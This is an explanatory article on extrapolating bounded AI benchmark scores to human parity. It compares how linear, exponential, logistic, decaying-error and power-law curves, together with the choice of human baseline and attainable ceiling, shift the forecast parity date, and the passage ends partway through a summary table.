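# Choosing a curve when extrapolating bounded AI scores to human parity

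## Bounded scores, human parity and trend lines

Extrapolation to human parity is a method of forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster fits a curve to the scores that successive AI systems have reached on a test, then extends it to find the date when it meets the human score. Forecasters have applied the method to machine translation, language models' prediction of text, and examinations in science, mathematics and programming. Most of these scores have a floor or a ceiling, so the trend has to bend somewhere, and the predicted date depends heavily on where the forecaster makes it bend.

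The people who use such dates have to commit money or policy years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation that language models mostly drafted and the authors checked, identifies them as government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories. It advises officials to prepare for a range of possible futures and to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. Google DeepMind also commissioned *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, extends current trends to the end of the decade.

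Extrapolating from a fitted curve is appealing partly because the alternatives are weak. A curve at least starts from numbers that anyone can check, whereas expert forecasts can change greatly with the exact question. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a closely related milestone.

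### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A system's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly, and its error rate is the remainder, so a system with 93% accuracy has an error rate of 7%.

A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks as the AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives a baseline of 81.2% for GPQA Diamond, based on the experts who validated the questions. It gives 93% as the best AI result for 2025. On a chart of scores against time, the baseline is a horizontal line called the parity line. The parity date is when the fitted curve crosses this line.

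Where the human parity line falls depends on which people are measured. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience, over more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. Both choices are defensible, but they would put the line in different places. Published figures disagree even for GPQA Diamond, where *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) puts experts at about 70%. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret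 images and found that 52 gave none.

### Floors and ceilings

Most benchmark scores are proportions, the number of tasks done correctly out of the number set, so they cannot exceed 100%. This limit is a hard bound because it follows from the definition of the measure, and a measure with such a limit is called a bounded metric. Rescaling can hide the bound but does not remove it. Stanford HAI plots the best AI score on each benchmark as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. On that scale, the 93% on GPQA Diamond becomes about 115%, which makes the curve look as if it could keep rising, but a perfect score would be only 123%.

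Systems usually stall short of the hard bound because benchmarks contain mistakes. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describes how benchmark makers freeze the answer key at release and later benchmarks copy the errors. Land's method flags suspect items from the answers of 114 models. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. A system that answers such an item correctly may still lose the mark. The attainable limit is the best value any system could reach in practice. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that knows everything scores 96%, and its irreducible error is 4%.

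Stanford HAI reports "invalid question rates" from 2% to 42%, with the highest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chart behind those figures plots the share of questions that were actually invalid among the fifty that a detection method ranked as most suspect, so 42% of GSM8K is not necessarily faulty, and its ceiling is not necessarily 58%.

The nature of the work can also set an attainable limit. Correcting a machine translation could in principle take an editor zero seconds, but even a perfect translation takes time to read and check.

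Forecasters re-express a bounded score in two ways. The first is the excess, which is the distance between the present value and the attainable limit. An error rate of 10% with a limit of 4% leaves an excess of 6 percentage points, which can halve every year indefinitely (6, 3, 1.5) without the error rate falling below 4%. The second is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 90% is a ratio of 9 to 1 and has log-odds of 2.2, while 99% has 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9. The move from 90% to 99% therefore counts for about as much as the move from 99% to 99.9%. Both moves cut the number of errors to a tenth, but the second is almost invisible on the ordinary scale.

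Some forecasters try to avoid the ceiling by using an unbounded measure. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and it has no upper limit. But METR estimates the horizon from success rates on a finite collection of tasks, and the estimate becomes imprecise when models can do nearly all of them. A note by one of the measure's creators, published by METR (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. It attributes the growing width of such intervals to the benchmark starting to saturate, meaning that scores are becoming too high to separate one system from another. Other benchmarks have the same problem, because each covers a limited range of difficulty, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, and models can run through that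 range in months.

### Continuing the curve

To extrapolate, a forecaster picks a family of curves, fits one as closely as possible to the past scores, follows it to the parity line and reads the date. Epoch AI defends this as the default for AI, with the forecaster looking at how a quantity has grown, investigating why, and assuming that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop.

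Extrapolation needs an existing trend. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that it is often the more reliable guide for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but a bad one for tasks that AI cannot yet do. A straight line through a row of near-zero scores would put success decades or centuries away, and benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines. Epoch AI accepts this restriction, and gave the autonomous proof of a substantive new theorem as an example of a task with no progress to extrapolate. AI systems have since achieved it.

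Even where a trend exists, several curves can fit it. Suppose that the best system on an invented benchmark scores 60%, 70% and 77.5% in three successive years. A forecaster could fit a straight line, or a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in accuracy and straight in log-odds. The error rate falls by a quarter each year, so the forecaster could also extend that decline. A forecaster who believes that 4% of the answer key is wrong could instead assume that the part of the error rate above 4% shrinks by a constant proportion each year. The table gives the largest gap between each curve and the three known scores, and the time from the latest score to a parity line at 85% or at 95%.

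| Curve | Worst miss on past scores | Years to 85% | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.8 points | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Logistic | 0.4 points | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Error rate falls by a quarter a year | none | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Excess over 4% falls in proportion | 0.1 points | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Three scores, each of which could easily be off by a point, are not enough to choose between these curves. The choice hardly matters for a human level of 85%, where the dates all fall within ten months of one another, but for a human level of 95% they span almost seven years. The curves diverge near the bound, where human baselines often lie because many tests consist of tasks that competent people mostly get right.

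Real data behave much the same way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (another S-shape, with a slower approach to its ceiling) and a straight line to the record scores on several benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic subjects, their respective values on the Akaike information criterion are 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0. This criterion measures fit to the data with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower is better, and by the usual rule of thumb a gap of less than two is too small to favour one model over another. The logistic curve levels off at 94%, while the straight line continues past 100%. Expert humans score about 90%, so the parity line lies about where the curves begin to diverge. Seven record scores are a weak test of any curve, but that number is not unusual for a benchmark that lasts a few years.

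Forecasters still have to choose a curve when the measure is unbounded. According to METR's note, the arrival of an automated programmer in one prominent forecast can move anywhere between 2028 and 2050 depending on a single parameter, which sets how sharply the growth of time horizons will accelerate.

### Fit, prediction and the job itself

Three questions about a parity date are easily confused: whether the curve fits the past scores, whether it predicts the next few, and whether crossing the parity line means that AI does the job as well as people.

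A curve that fits past scores well will not necessarily predict future ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Krakauer's best-fitting curve is a Gompertz that fits the past scores well but levels off at an impossible 104%. The only direct test of a forecast is to compare it with results that were not used to make it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports one such test on a scale that merges many benchmarks. A forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. That date was chosen as close to the worst case, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were just arriving. The result is fairly encouraging for short-run forecasts, but it is little evidence of how a curve behaves near a ceiling, which the merged scale was meant to avoid.

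Even if a curve correctly predicts when AI will reach human parity, reaching it may mean less than it seems to, because a parity line compares average scores on set tasks and a job may demand more. In its note, METR warns that a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length is not ready to take them over, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Burnell and colleagues say that their own proposed ability tests are no substitute for trying a system out on the actual workflow.

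On Epoch AI's podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski recalled that in 2020 he would have expected a system able to answer GPQA-style questions to change the economy far more than such systems did when they reached 50%. His colleague Greg Burnham thought that expectation was mistaken, because a high GPQA score shows that a system can answer self-contained science questions of that sort and was never evidence about the rest of a scientist's work. Burnham's interpretation is the safer way to read a parity date, though, as Adamczewski objected, it leaves open how broad that category of questions is.

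Adoption also takes time. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it visibly affects the economy. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. AI may well spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a benchmark curve can at most estimate when the capability first exists.

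Capability itself can lag behind benchmark scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, according to its *Our latest work* page. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results.

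## Fixing the parity line and the limit of the score

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to set the score that counts as human and the highest score any system could get. Both involve judgement, and a mistake in either can shift the parity date by years or leave no date.

### Which people

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that Epoch AI held at MIT to find a human score for the benchmark. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, and each team had 4.5 hours, internet access and 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best AI system on FrontierMath at the time, scored 22%, or about five questions. That was higher than the average team's score but lower than the share of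 questions that at least one team solved. Whether o4-mini had reached human parity therefore depended on which of these two human scores was used as the parity line.

The pooled line is odd because it rises with the number of teams. If every team has an independent 10% chance of solving a question, at least one of eight teams will solve it 57% of the time, and at least one of sixteen will solve it 81% of the time. A forecaster may still want the pooled line as a stand-in for the best a whole profession can do, but then the machine should also get credit for any question it solves in at least one of many attempts. The gain from pooling may be small for machines. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled the past runs of several models, which had solved only 13 problems, 5% of the set, that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had solved.

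The right parity line depends on what decision the forecast is for. An employer who wants to hand over routine work needs to compare AI with the typical competent worker, while someone asking when AI will push a field forward needs to compare it with that field's best people. In translation, the line can be a length of time, such as how long an editor takes to correct a colleague's work.

When two published baselines disagree and neither is clearly wrong, it is better to report a parity date for each. GPQA Diamond has two such expert baselines. The best AI score for 2025 is above both, so the choice between them only changes how long ago AI reached parity on that benchmark.

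### How good the hired people were

METR's time horizon depends on human performance to set the length of each task, and so does any claim that a model has caught up with people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, for which METR observed or estimated the time a person would need. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against task length and reads the horizon off that curve.

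In its note on the measure's limitations, METR explains how it estimated the human times. It hired professionals who would be slower than the top engineers at AI laboratories. It left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and counting them would have made the tasks look longer. It averaged the successful times with the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would have given figures about 25% higher.

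ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If horizons double about every seven months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date for reaching any given task length by about eight months, and counting failed attempts brings it forward by two to four months.

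That is reassuring as long as the error is the same at all task lengths. If METR's stronger recruits tended to take the harder tasks, the trend could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. METR's note reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

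A sharper dispute concerns what success rate to expect of people. METR reports horizons at fixed success rates, usually 50% or 80%. A forum essay, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, objects that people do not reach those rates on long tasks either. On the curve fitted to METR's recruits, human success falls to 50% at 98 minutes and 22% at 16 hours. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, so by that standard it was already ahead of them.

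The essay draws one logistic curve for people and one for the model, and finds the task length at which they cross. The model is more reliable on tasks shorter than this, and people are more reliable on longer ones. For GPT-5 the crossing came at about 4.5 hours, where both would succeed a little over a third of the time. Once a model's success rate falls no faster with task length than people's does, the crossing goes to infinity and the model is ahead at every length. The essay estimates when this will happen by fitting a hyperbola to the crossings of successive models, because a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite time.

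METR objects that its recruits had poor incentives to finish long tasks, so their success rates understate what people can do. To account for this, the author repeated the projection with hypothetical, more reliable people.

| Human success rate at 16 hours | Date the model passes people at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's recruits) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

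Then METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, and the crossing jumped from 440 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warns against reading anything into that figure, which is so large because the slopes of the two curves were nearly equal (−0.40 for the model and −0.38 for people). Against METR's recruits, though, parity had in effect arrived in early 2026. If people are assumed to be about twice as good at 16 hours, the estimate stayed at the end of the year.

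The author rightly concludes that a better baseline does not change the date much, but it completely changes how the model compares with people. Against this baseline, Opus 4.5 was ahead only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes, slightly worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The date is stable largely because the hyperbola is very steep near its end. With an exponential curve, the model would never pass people at every task length, and extending the trend in the slopes alone gives about 2029. The hypothetical people in the baseline may also be too weak. The author flattened their curve but kept its starting point, so they still fail 7 or 8% of one-minute tasks, and well-paid professionals would presumably do better.

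METR is right that its baseline is weak, and the author agrees that better ones are needed. Until someone collects them, the early-2026 crossing supports only the claim that, on METR's kind of task, the model had caught up with the people METR hired, on the terms METR offered them.

### Taking out lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a system that knows nothing still scores something. The usual correction puts guessing at 0 and the best possible score at 1:

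adjusted score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Epoch AI corrects for chance on every benchmark that needs it before merging the scores into its capabilities index. GPQA Diamond offers four options, so chance is 25%. With a maximum of 100%, the two human baselines of 70% and 81.2% become 60% and 75%, and the AI score of 93% becomes 91%. The parity line needs the same correction as the AI scores, which is easy to forget when the two come from different publications.

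Correcting for guessing doesn't change the parity date given by a straight line, because it stretches the scores and the parity line equally. It changes the date given by an S-curve, because log-odds depend on the floor and ceiling. In an invented four-option test, the best system scores 40%, 55% and 70% in successive years, and people score 85%. A straight line reaches parity one year after the last score, with or without the correction. A logistic curve takes 1.4 years on the raw scores and 1.1 years on the corrected ones. If 4% of the answer key is also wrong, so that the maximum score is 96%, the logistic curve takes 1.2 years.

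### Faulty items and the ceiling

The maximum in that formula is the attainable limit, and FrontierMath shows how badly a forecaster can misjudge it. When the benchmark was released, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of its problems had errors, which would put the limit at 93%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public sample problem with a wording mistake, where several models had been correctly answering the question as written. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

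The human review that followed found more errors. Epoch AI now puts the error rate of the original version, v1, at 43% for Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) and 40% for Tier 4 (research level). The corrected version, v2, came out on 12 June 2026. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

For its index, Epoch AI rescales the old scores to the lower ceilings, 57% and 60%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the v1 problems of Tiers 1–3, which is 41% of the attainable score under the original error estimate and 67% under the audited one. A forecaster using the original estimate would have placed the model less than halfway up the curve, when it was two-thirds of the way.

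When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the v2 score. Joining rescaled v1 scores to v2 scores in one series is reasonable, but it assumes that the repaired problems are about as hard as the ones that were sound from the start. The v2 ceiling is certainly much higher. OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 (v2) in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, which is all but about one of the 43 problems and far above what v1 should have allowed.

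Rescaling by the error rate also ignores the credit that models sometimes earn on faulty items, which can happen when a model makes the same mistake as the answer key or has seen the expected answer in training. If a share e of all items is faulty and a share g of those still earns credit, the ceiling is 1 − e(1 − g). With e at 43% and g at 10%, the ceiling rises from 57% to 61%.

Programming benchmarks have the same problem. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, citing flawed tests and tasks that had leaked into training data. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

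Given this record, a ceiling of 100%, or one based on a benchmark maker's own early estimate of the benchmark's errors, is a poor default. It is safer to look for an independent audit first and to try several ceilings. Epoch AI started a series of such audits, called Benchmark Reviews, in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Benchmarks that no longer separate systems

Near the ceiling, scores also bunch together until a new record may be due to chance alone. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's apparent maximum score. If the top systems are indistinguishable but still some way below that maximum, they call it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. The definition of saturation doesn't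 involve human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

They started with the benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers and in widely cited papers, and narrowed them to 60 text-only ones. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which measures how large a gap chance alone would produce. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

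The figure of nearly half depends on an unusual standard error. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it with the square root of the number of test items, instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. For a 400-item benchmark with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 86%, this gives a high index of 0.86, whereas using all 400 items gives a low one of 0.05. When they recalculated the index with the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

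The formula also contains no ceiling. The team used the best score so far instead, so five systems tied at 30% would count as saturated just like five tied at 95%. A high index is a sign that the latest differences are noise, but it doesn't show that the latest record is the attainable limit.

A benchmark's age and a small number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old. The age trend was not statistically significant alone, but it persisted when the team modelled all the factors together. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

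Several supposed protections against saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with secret test sets were as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 had secret sets. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable only because they were younger. Expert-written benchmarks did hold up better than others of a similar age. Benchmarks with documented faults were more often saturated, but they were also about 20 months older on average, and the study cannot separate the effects of faults and age.

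### When the line and the limit collide

The parity line is sometimes above the highest attainable score. On Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath v1, for example, faulty problems would have put a parity line of 60% out of reach. A straight-line extrapolation would still have given a date for reaching it, while a curve that levels off at 57% would correctly have given none. METR describes a similar problem for reliability. If mislabelled tasks limit benchmark scores to 98%, the estimated horizon at 99% success is zero for every model, however capable. A human baseline can also be too high if the people measured helped write the answer key, since they will agree with its mistakes.

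If the curve gives no parity date, this test cannot show parity, but AI may still reach it. The remedy is to rescore people and machines on only the sound items. Raising the assumed ceiling until the curve produces a date hides the problem.

A parity line slightly below the limit is more misleading, because the curve does give a date. Suppose people score 95%, the best system scores 86%, and the gap between its score and the limit halves every year. The table shows how long the system takes to reach parity under four assumptions about the limit.

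| Attainable limit | Excess now | Excess at parity | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 11 points | 2 points | 2.5 |
| 96% | 10 points | 1 point | 3.3 |
| 95.5% | 9.5 points | 0.5 points | 4.2 |
| 95% | 9 points | none | never |

Each halving of the gap between the parity line and the score's limit adds roughly another year to the forecast. Few benchmarks have been audited well enough to tell a limit of 95% from one of 97%, and the human score is no more precise. On a 200-item test, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In such cases a forecaster can say when the system will come within a few points of people, but needs a harder or cleaner test to date the exact crossing.

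The last difficulty arises when people and machines have answered different questions. Suppose a benchmark is half easy and half hard, and people solve 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. Their true score is 60%. If the organisers save money by testing people on a sample that is three-quarters easy, the baseline comes out at 75%, and the estimated parity date is too late. To correct this, the organisers can record human success separately for each level of difficulty and weight the levels as the full benchmark does. A baseline from a short competition like the one at MIT needs this adjustment before it can be used for all of FrontierMath, and a baseline from before the June 2026 corrections must be measured again wherever the problems changed.

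Reweighting fails where people have not attempted the hard items. METR's human curve comes from tasks that take less than a day. Extrapolated to month-long tasks, it gives people a success rate of about 3%, which nobody has tested. The missing human data matter more as models improve, because the comparison moves to longer tasks, where those data are scarcest and most expensive to collect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

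## Four curves and the parity dates they give

Once the parity line and the ceiling are fixed, the forecaster has to choose a curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, sorts growth curves into S-curves, exponential growth laws and power laws. AI forecasters mostly use these three families and the straight line.

The four curves below are all fitted to the same invented example. The best system on a test scores 40%, the best system a year later scores 60%, and people score 90%. Two scores would be a poor basis for a real forecast, but every curve passes exactly through both, so any difference between the parity dates comes from the choice of curve.

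### Making the curve straight

Each family has a transformation that turns its curve into a straight line. The forecaster transforms the scores, fits a line to them and finds where the fitted line meets the transformed parity line. In the table, s is the score, t is time in years, P is the parity line and K is the ceiling, the attainable limit of the score. K − s is the excess, the part of the error above its floor. If K is 100%, the floor is zero and the excess is the whole error rate.

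| Curve | Formula | What gives a straight line | Parity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | s = a + bt | s against t | (P − a) / b |
| Exponential growth of the score | s = A·e^(rt) | ln s against t | ln(P/A) / r |
| Exponential decay of the error | s = K − B·e^(−rt) | ln(K − s) against t | ln(B/(K − P)) / r |
| Logistic | s = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | ln(s/(K − s)) against t | m + ln(P/(K − P)) / r |
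| Power-law decay of the error | s = K − B·(t − t₀)^(−β) | ln(K − s) against ln(t − t₀) | t₀ + (B/(K − P))^(1/β) |

The past scores determine most of the constants, including m, the date when the logistic curve reaches half of K, its inflection point. The forecaster usually has to supply K and the power law's starting date, t₀.

With two readings a year apart, s₁ and s₂, the first four rows reduce to one calculation. If g is the transformation, then

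years from the second reading to parity = (g(P) − g(s₂)) / (g(s₂) − g(s₁))

This is the distance still to cover divided by the distance covered in the past year, both on the transformed scale.

### Curves that ignore the ceiling

The linear curve needs no transformation. The score rose 20 points in a year and has 30 to go, so parity is 30/20 = 1.5 years away. A straight line assumes that the score will gain as many points next year as it did last year, however few remain. Here it reaches 100% two years after the second reading and 120% a year later.

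Exponential growth assumes that each year's gain is proportional to the score already reached. The score grew by half, from 40% to 60%. Growing by half again takes it to 90%, so parity is 1.0 years away. The curve passes 100% about three months later and reaches 135% by the end of the second year.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 essay, found this fault in charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI. One chart fitted an exponential to five scores on GDPval, a benchmark that compares models' work with that of human experts. The fitted score doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026. At that rate, rising by a factor of 1.15 to 100% takes about 47 days, so the curve passed 100% around 21 April, even though it fitted the five points very closely.

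Exponential growth makes sense for a measure without a ceiling, such as METR's time horizon. It can also describe the early growth of a bounded score, while nearly all the tasks are still unsolved, but that phase is over by the time the score reaches 40%.

### Exponential decay of the error

A forecaster can apply the exponential to what is left instead of to what the systems have achieved. This curve assumes that each year removes a fixed share of the remaining error. In the example, the error rate fell from 60% to 40%, so it shrinks by a third each year. Parity means an error rate of 10%, a quarter of the present one, and

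ln(40/10) / ln(60/40) = 1.386 / 0.405 = 3.4 years

The score goes from 60% to 73%, 82%, 88% and 92% in successive years. Each gain is smaller than the last, and the curve approaches 100% without reaching it. People sometimes call both this pattern and the growth in the previous section "exponential improvement", although the earlier curve puts parity a year away and this one puts it more than three years away.

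If 8% of the items are faulty and no system can score on them, the ceiling is 92% and the error rate has a floor of 8%. Error above that floor has fallen from 52 points to 32 and would be 2 at parity, so reaching parity would take ln(32/2) / ln(52/32) = 2.773 / 0.486 = 5.7 years. The floor adds more than two years to the forecast because it is close to the human error rate.

### Logistic curves

The logistic curve combines the two exponentials. The yearly gain is proportional both to the score reached and to the distance left, so it is small at the start, largest at the inflection point and small again near the ceiling. On the log-odds scale, each year adds the same amount. With a ceiling of 100%, the odds of a right answer went from 40/60 = 0.67 to 60/40 = 1.5, a factor of 2.25. Parity needs odds of 90/10 = 9, which is six times the present odds, and

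ln(6) / ln(2.25) = 1.792 / 0.811 = 2.2 years

The logistic S-curve reaches parity more than a year before the decaying-error curve because it reduces errors faster near the top. Once nearly all the answers are right, multiplying the odds by 2.25 means dividing the number of errors by about 2.25, whereas the decaying-error curve divides them by only 1.5. The logistic curve takes its growth rate in the odds from the middle years, when the score was rising fastest, and keeps that rate all the way to parity.

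Whether that is reasonable depends on the test. If systems' ability rises by a constant amount each year and the items are about equally hard, the score will follow a logistic curve. If a small group of items is much harder than the rest, scores will rise more slowly near the top, and a curve whose error decays to a floor may fit better.

The parity date from a logistic curve depends on the ceiling, K. If K is 92%, the ratio of the score to the distance left went from 40/52 = 0.77 to 60/32 = 1.88, a factor of 2.44. Parity needs a ratio of 90/2 = 45, or 24 times the present one, and ln(24) / ln(2.44) gives 3.6 years. If K is 88%, the curve never reaches 90%, so there is no parity date on this test, and the formula fails because 90/(−2) is negative and has no real logarithm. Estimating K from the scores themselves, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) does in effect when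 it fits S-curves to METR's time horizons, is a separate and harder problem.

A score can also have a floor above zero, such as the chance level on a multiple-choice test. The scaled logit, ln((s − a)/(b − s)), handles a score s with floor a and ceiling b. The forecaster transforms the data, forecasts on the new scale and transforms the result back, which keeps the forecast between a and b. *Forecasting within limits* (Hyndman, 2014) uses this method to keep forecast egg prices between 50 and 400 cents. In the running example, a floor of 25% brings the logistic parity date forward from 2.2 years to 1.6.

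sktime, a software library for time series, includes the same transformation along with versions for data with one bound. For data with only a ceiling it uses −ln(b − s), which amounts to exponential decay of the error. A forecaster who sets an upper bound and leaves the lower one blank has therefore chosen between two curves, and in this example has moved the date by more than a year.

Some benchmarks have ceilings that are not percentages. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic curves with a ceiling of 1 to every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. For RE-Bench they used a ceiling of 1.67, the average of its makers' estimates of the best achievable result on each task. They forecast when systems would score 1, which is 60% of that ceiling, where a logistic curve is still steep.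 The forecast date therefore depends far less on the exact ceiling than it would with a parity line of 90% and a ceiling of 92%.

Any bounded score must slow down as it nears its ceiling, so a logistic fit is not by itself evidence that AI progress is slowing. The essay on Mollick's charts comes close to treating it as evidence when it describes them as showing "logistic, slowing improvement". Pimpale and colleagues' preferred method shows how scores can slow while ability rises steadily. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers, and then a logistic curve from the rating to the benchmark score. Ratings rose in a nearly straight line, while scores flattened as they neared the ceiling.

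A logistic function of a straight line is still a logistic curve, so the two steps give the same shape as fitting scores directly to dates. Their advantage is that the second step can use every model with a rating and a score, while the first uses only the record-setting models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a similar approach with its merged capability score, which rises by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend in a straight line to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This steady rise appears as a straight line on the merged scale, exponential growth in time horizons and an S-curve in benchmark scores.

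### Power laws and the starting date

Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the error by another fixed factor. If the input is the time since the start, each doubling of that time cuts the error by the same proportion. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the error falls by a smaller percentage each year.

Suppose elapsed time is measured from one year before the first reading, so the readings come at years 1 and 2. The error rate fell from 60% to 40% as elapsed time doubled, so β = ln(1.5)/ln(2) = 0.585. Reaching 10% takes ln(4)/ln(1.5) = 3.42 further reductions by the same factor, as with exponential decay, but each now requires a doubling of elapsed time instead of one year. Elapsed time must therefore grow by a factor of 2^3.42 = 10.7, from 2 years to 21.4, so the error rate reaches 10% 19.4 years after the second reading.

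If time is counted from five years before the first reading, the readings come at years 5 and 6, and each step multiplies elapsed time by only 1.2. Since 1.2^3.42 = 1.87, parity comes at year 11.2, which is 5.2 years after the second reading.

| Years from the start of the clock to the first reading | Exponent β | Years from the second reading to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 62.7 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 19.4 |
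| 2 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 4.25 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 40.7 | 3.5 |

Every row uses the same scores. The power law's result changes with the assumed start date because the curve depends on ratios of elapsed time, which can't be calculated without a start date. The other curves depend only on differences between dates. Counting years from 2000 instead of 2020, for example, changes the constant B in an exponential but not the parity date, since e^(−r(t + 20)) = e^(−20r) × e^(−rt). As the power law's assumed start moves back, each year becomes a smaller fraction of the elapsed time, and the result approaches the 3.4 years given by exponential decay.

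A forecaster could start the clock at the release of the benchmark, at the first language model or at the founding of the field, and the scores would not rule out any of these. With more readings, the forecaster could also fit the starting date, but an earlier start and a larger exponent produce almost the same curve over a short record, so the data constrain the date poorly.

Power laws have a long history in psychology, where the input has a natural zero because the experimenter counts the practice trials. *Refining the Law of Practice* compares two formulas for how people's response times fall with practice, α + βN^(−r) and α + βe^(−rN), where N is usually the number of trials and α is the time that practice cannot improve on. These are the last and third rows of the table of formulas, respectively, each with a floor of α. For AI, the closest equivalent to practice is the computation used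 to train a model, which also has a natural zero.

### The dates side by side

The table gives all the results, with the score that each curve predicts one year after the second reading.

| Curve | Score next year | Years to 90% | At the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth of the score | 90% | 1.0 | Passes 100% after 1.3 years |
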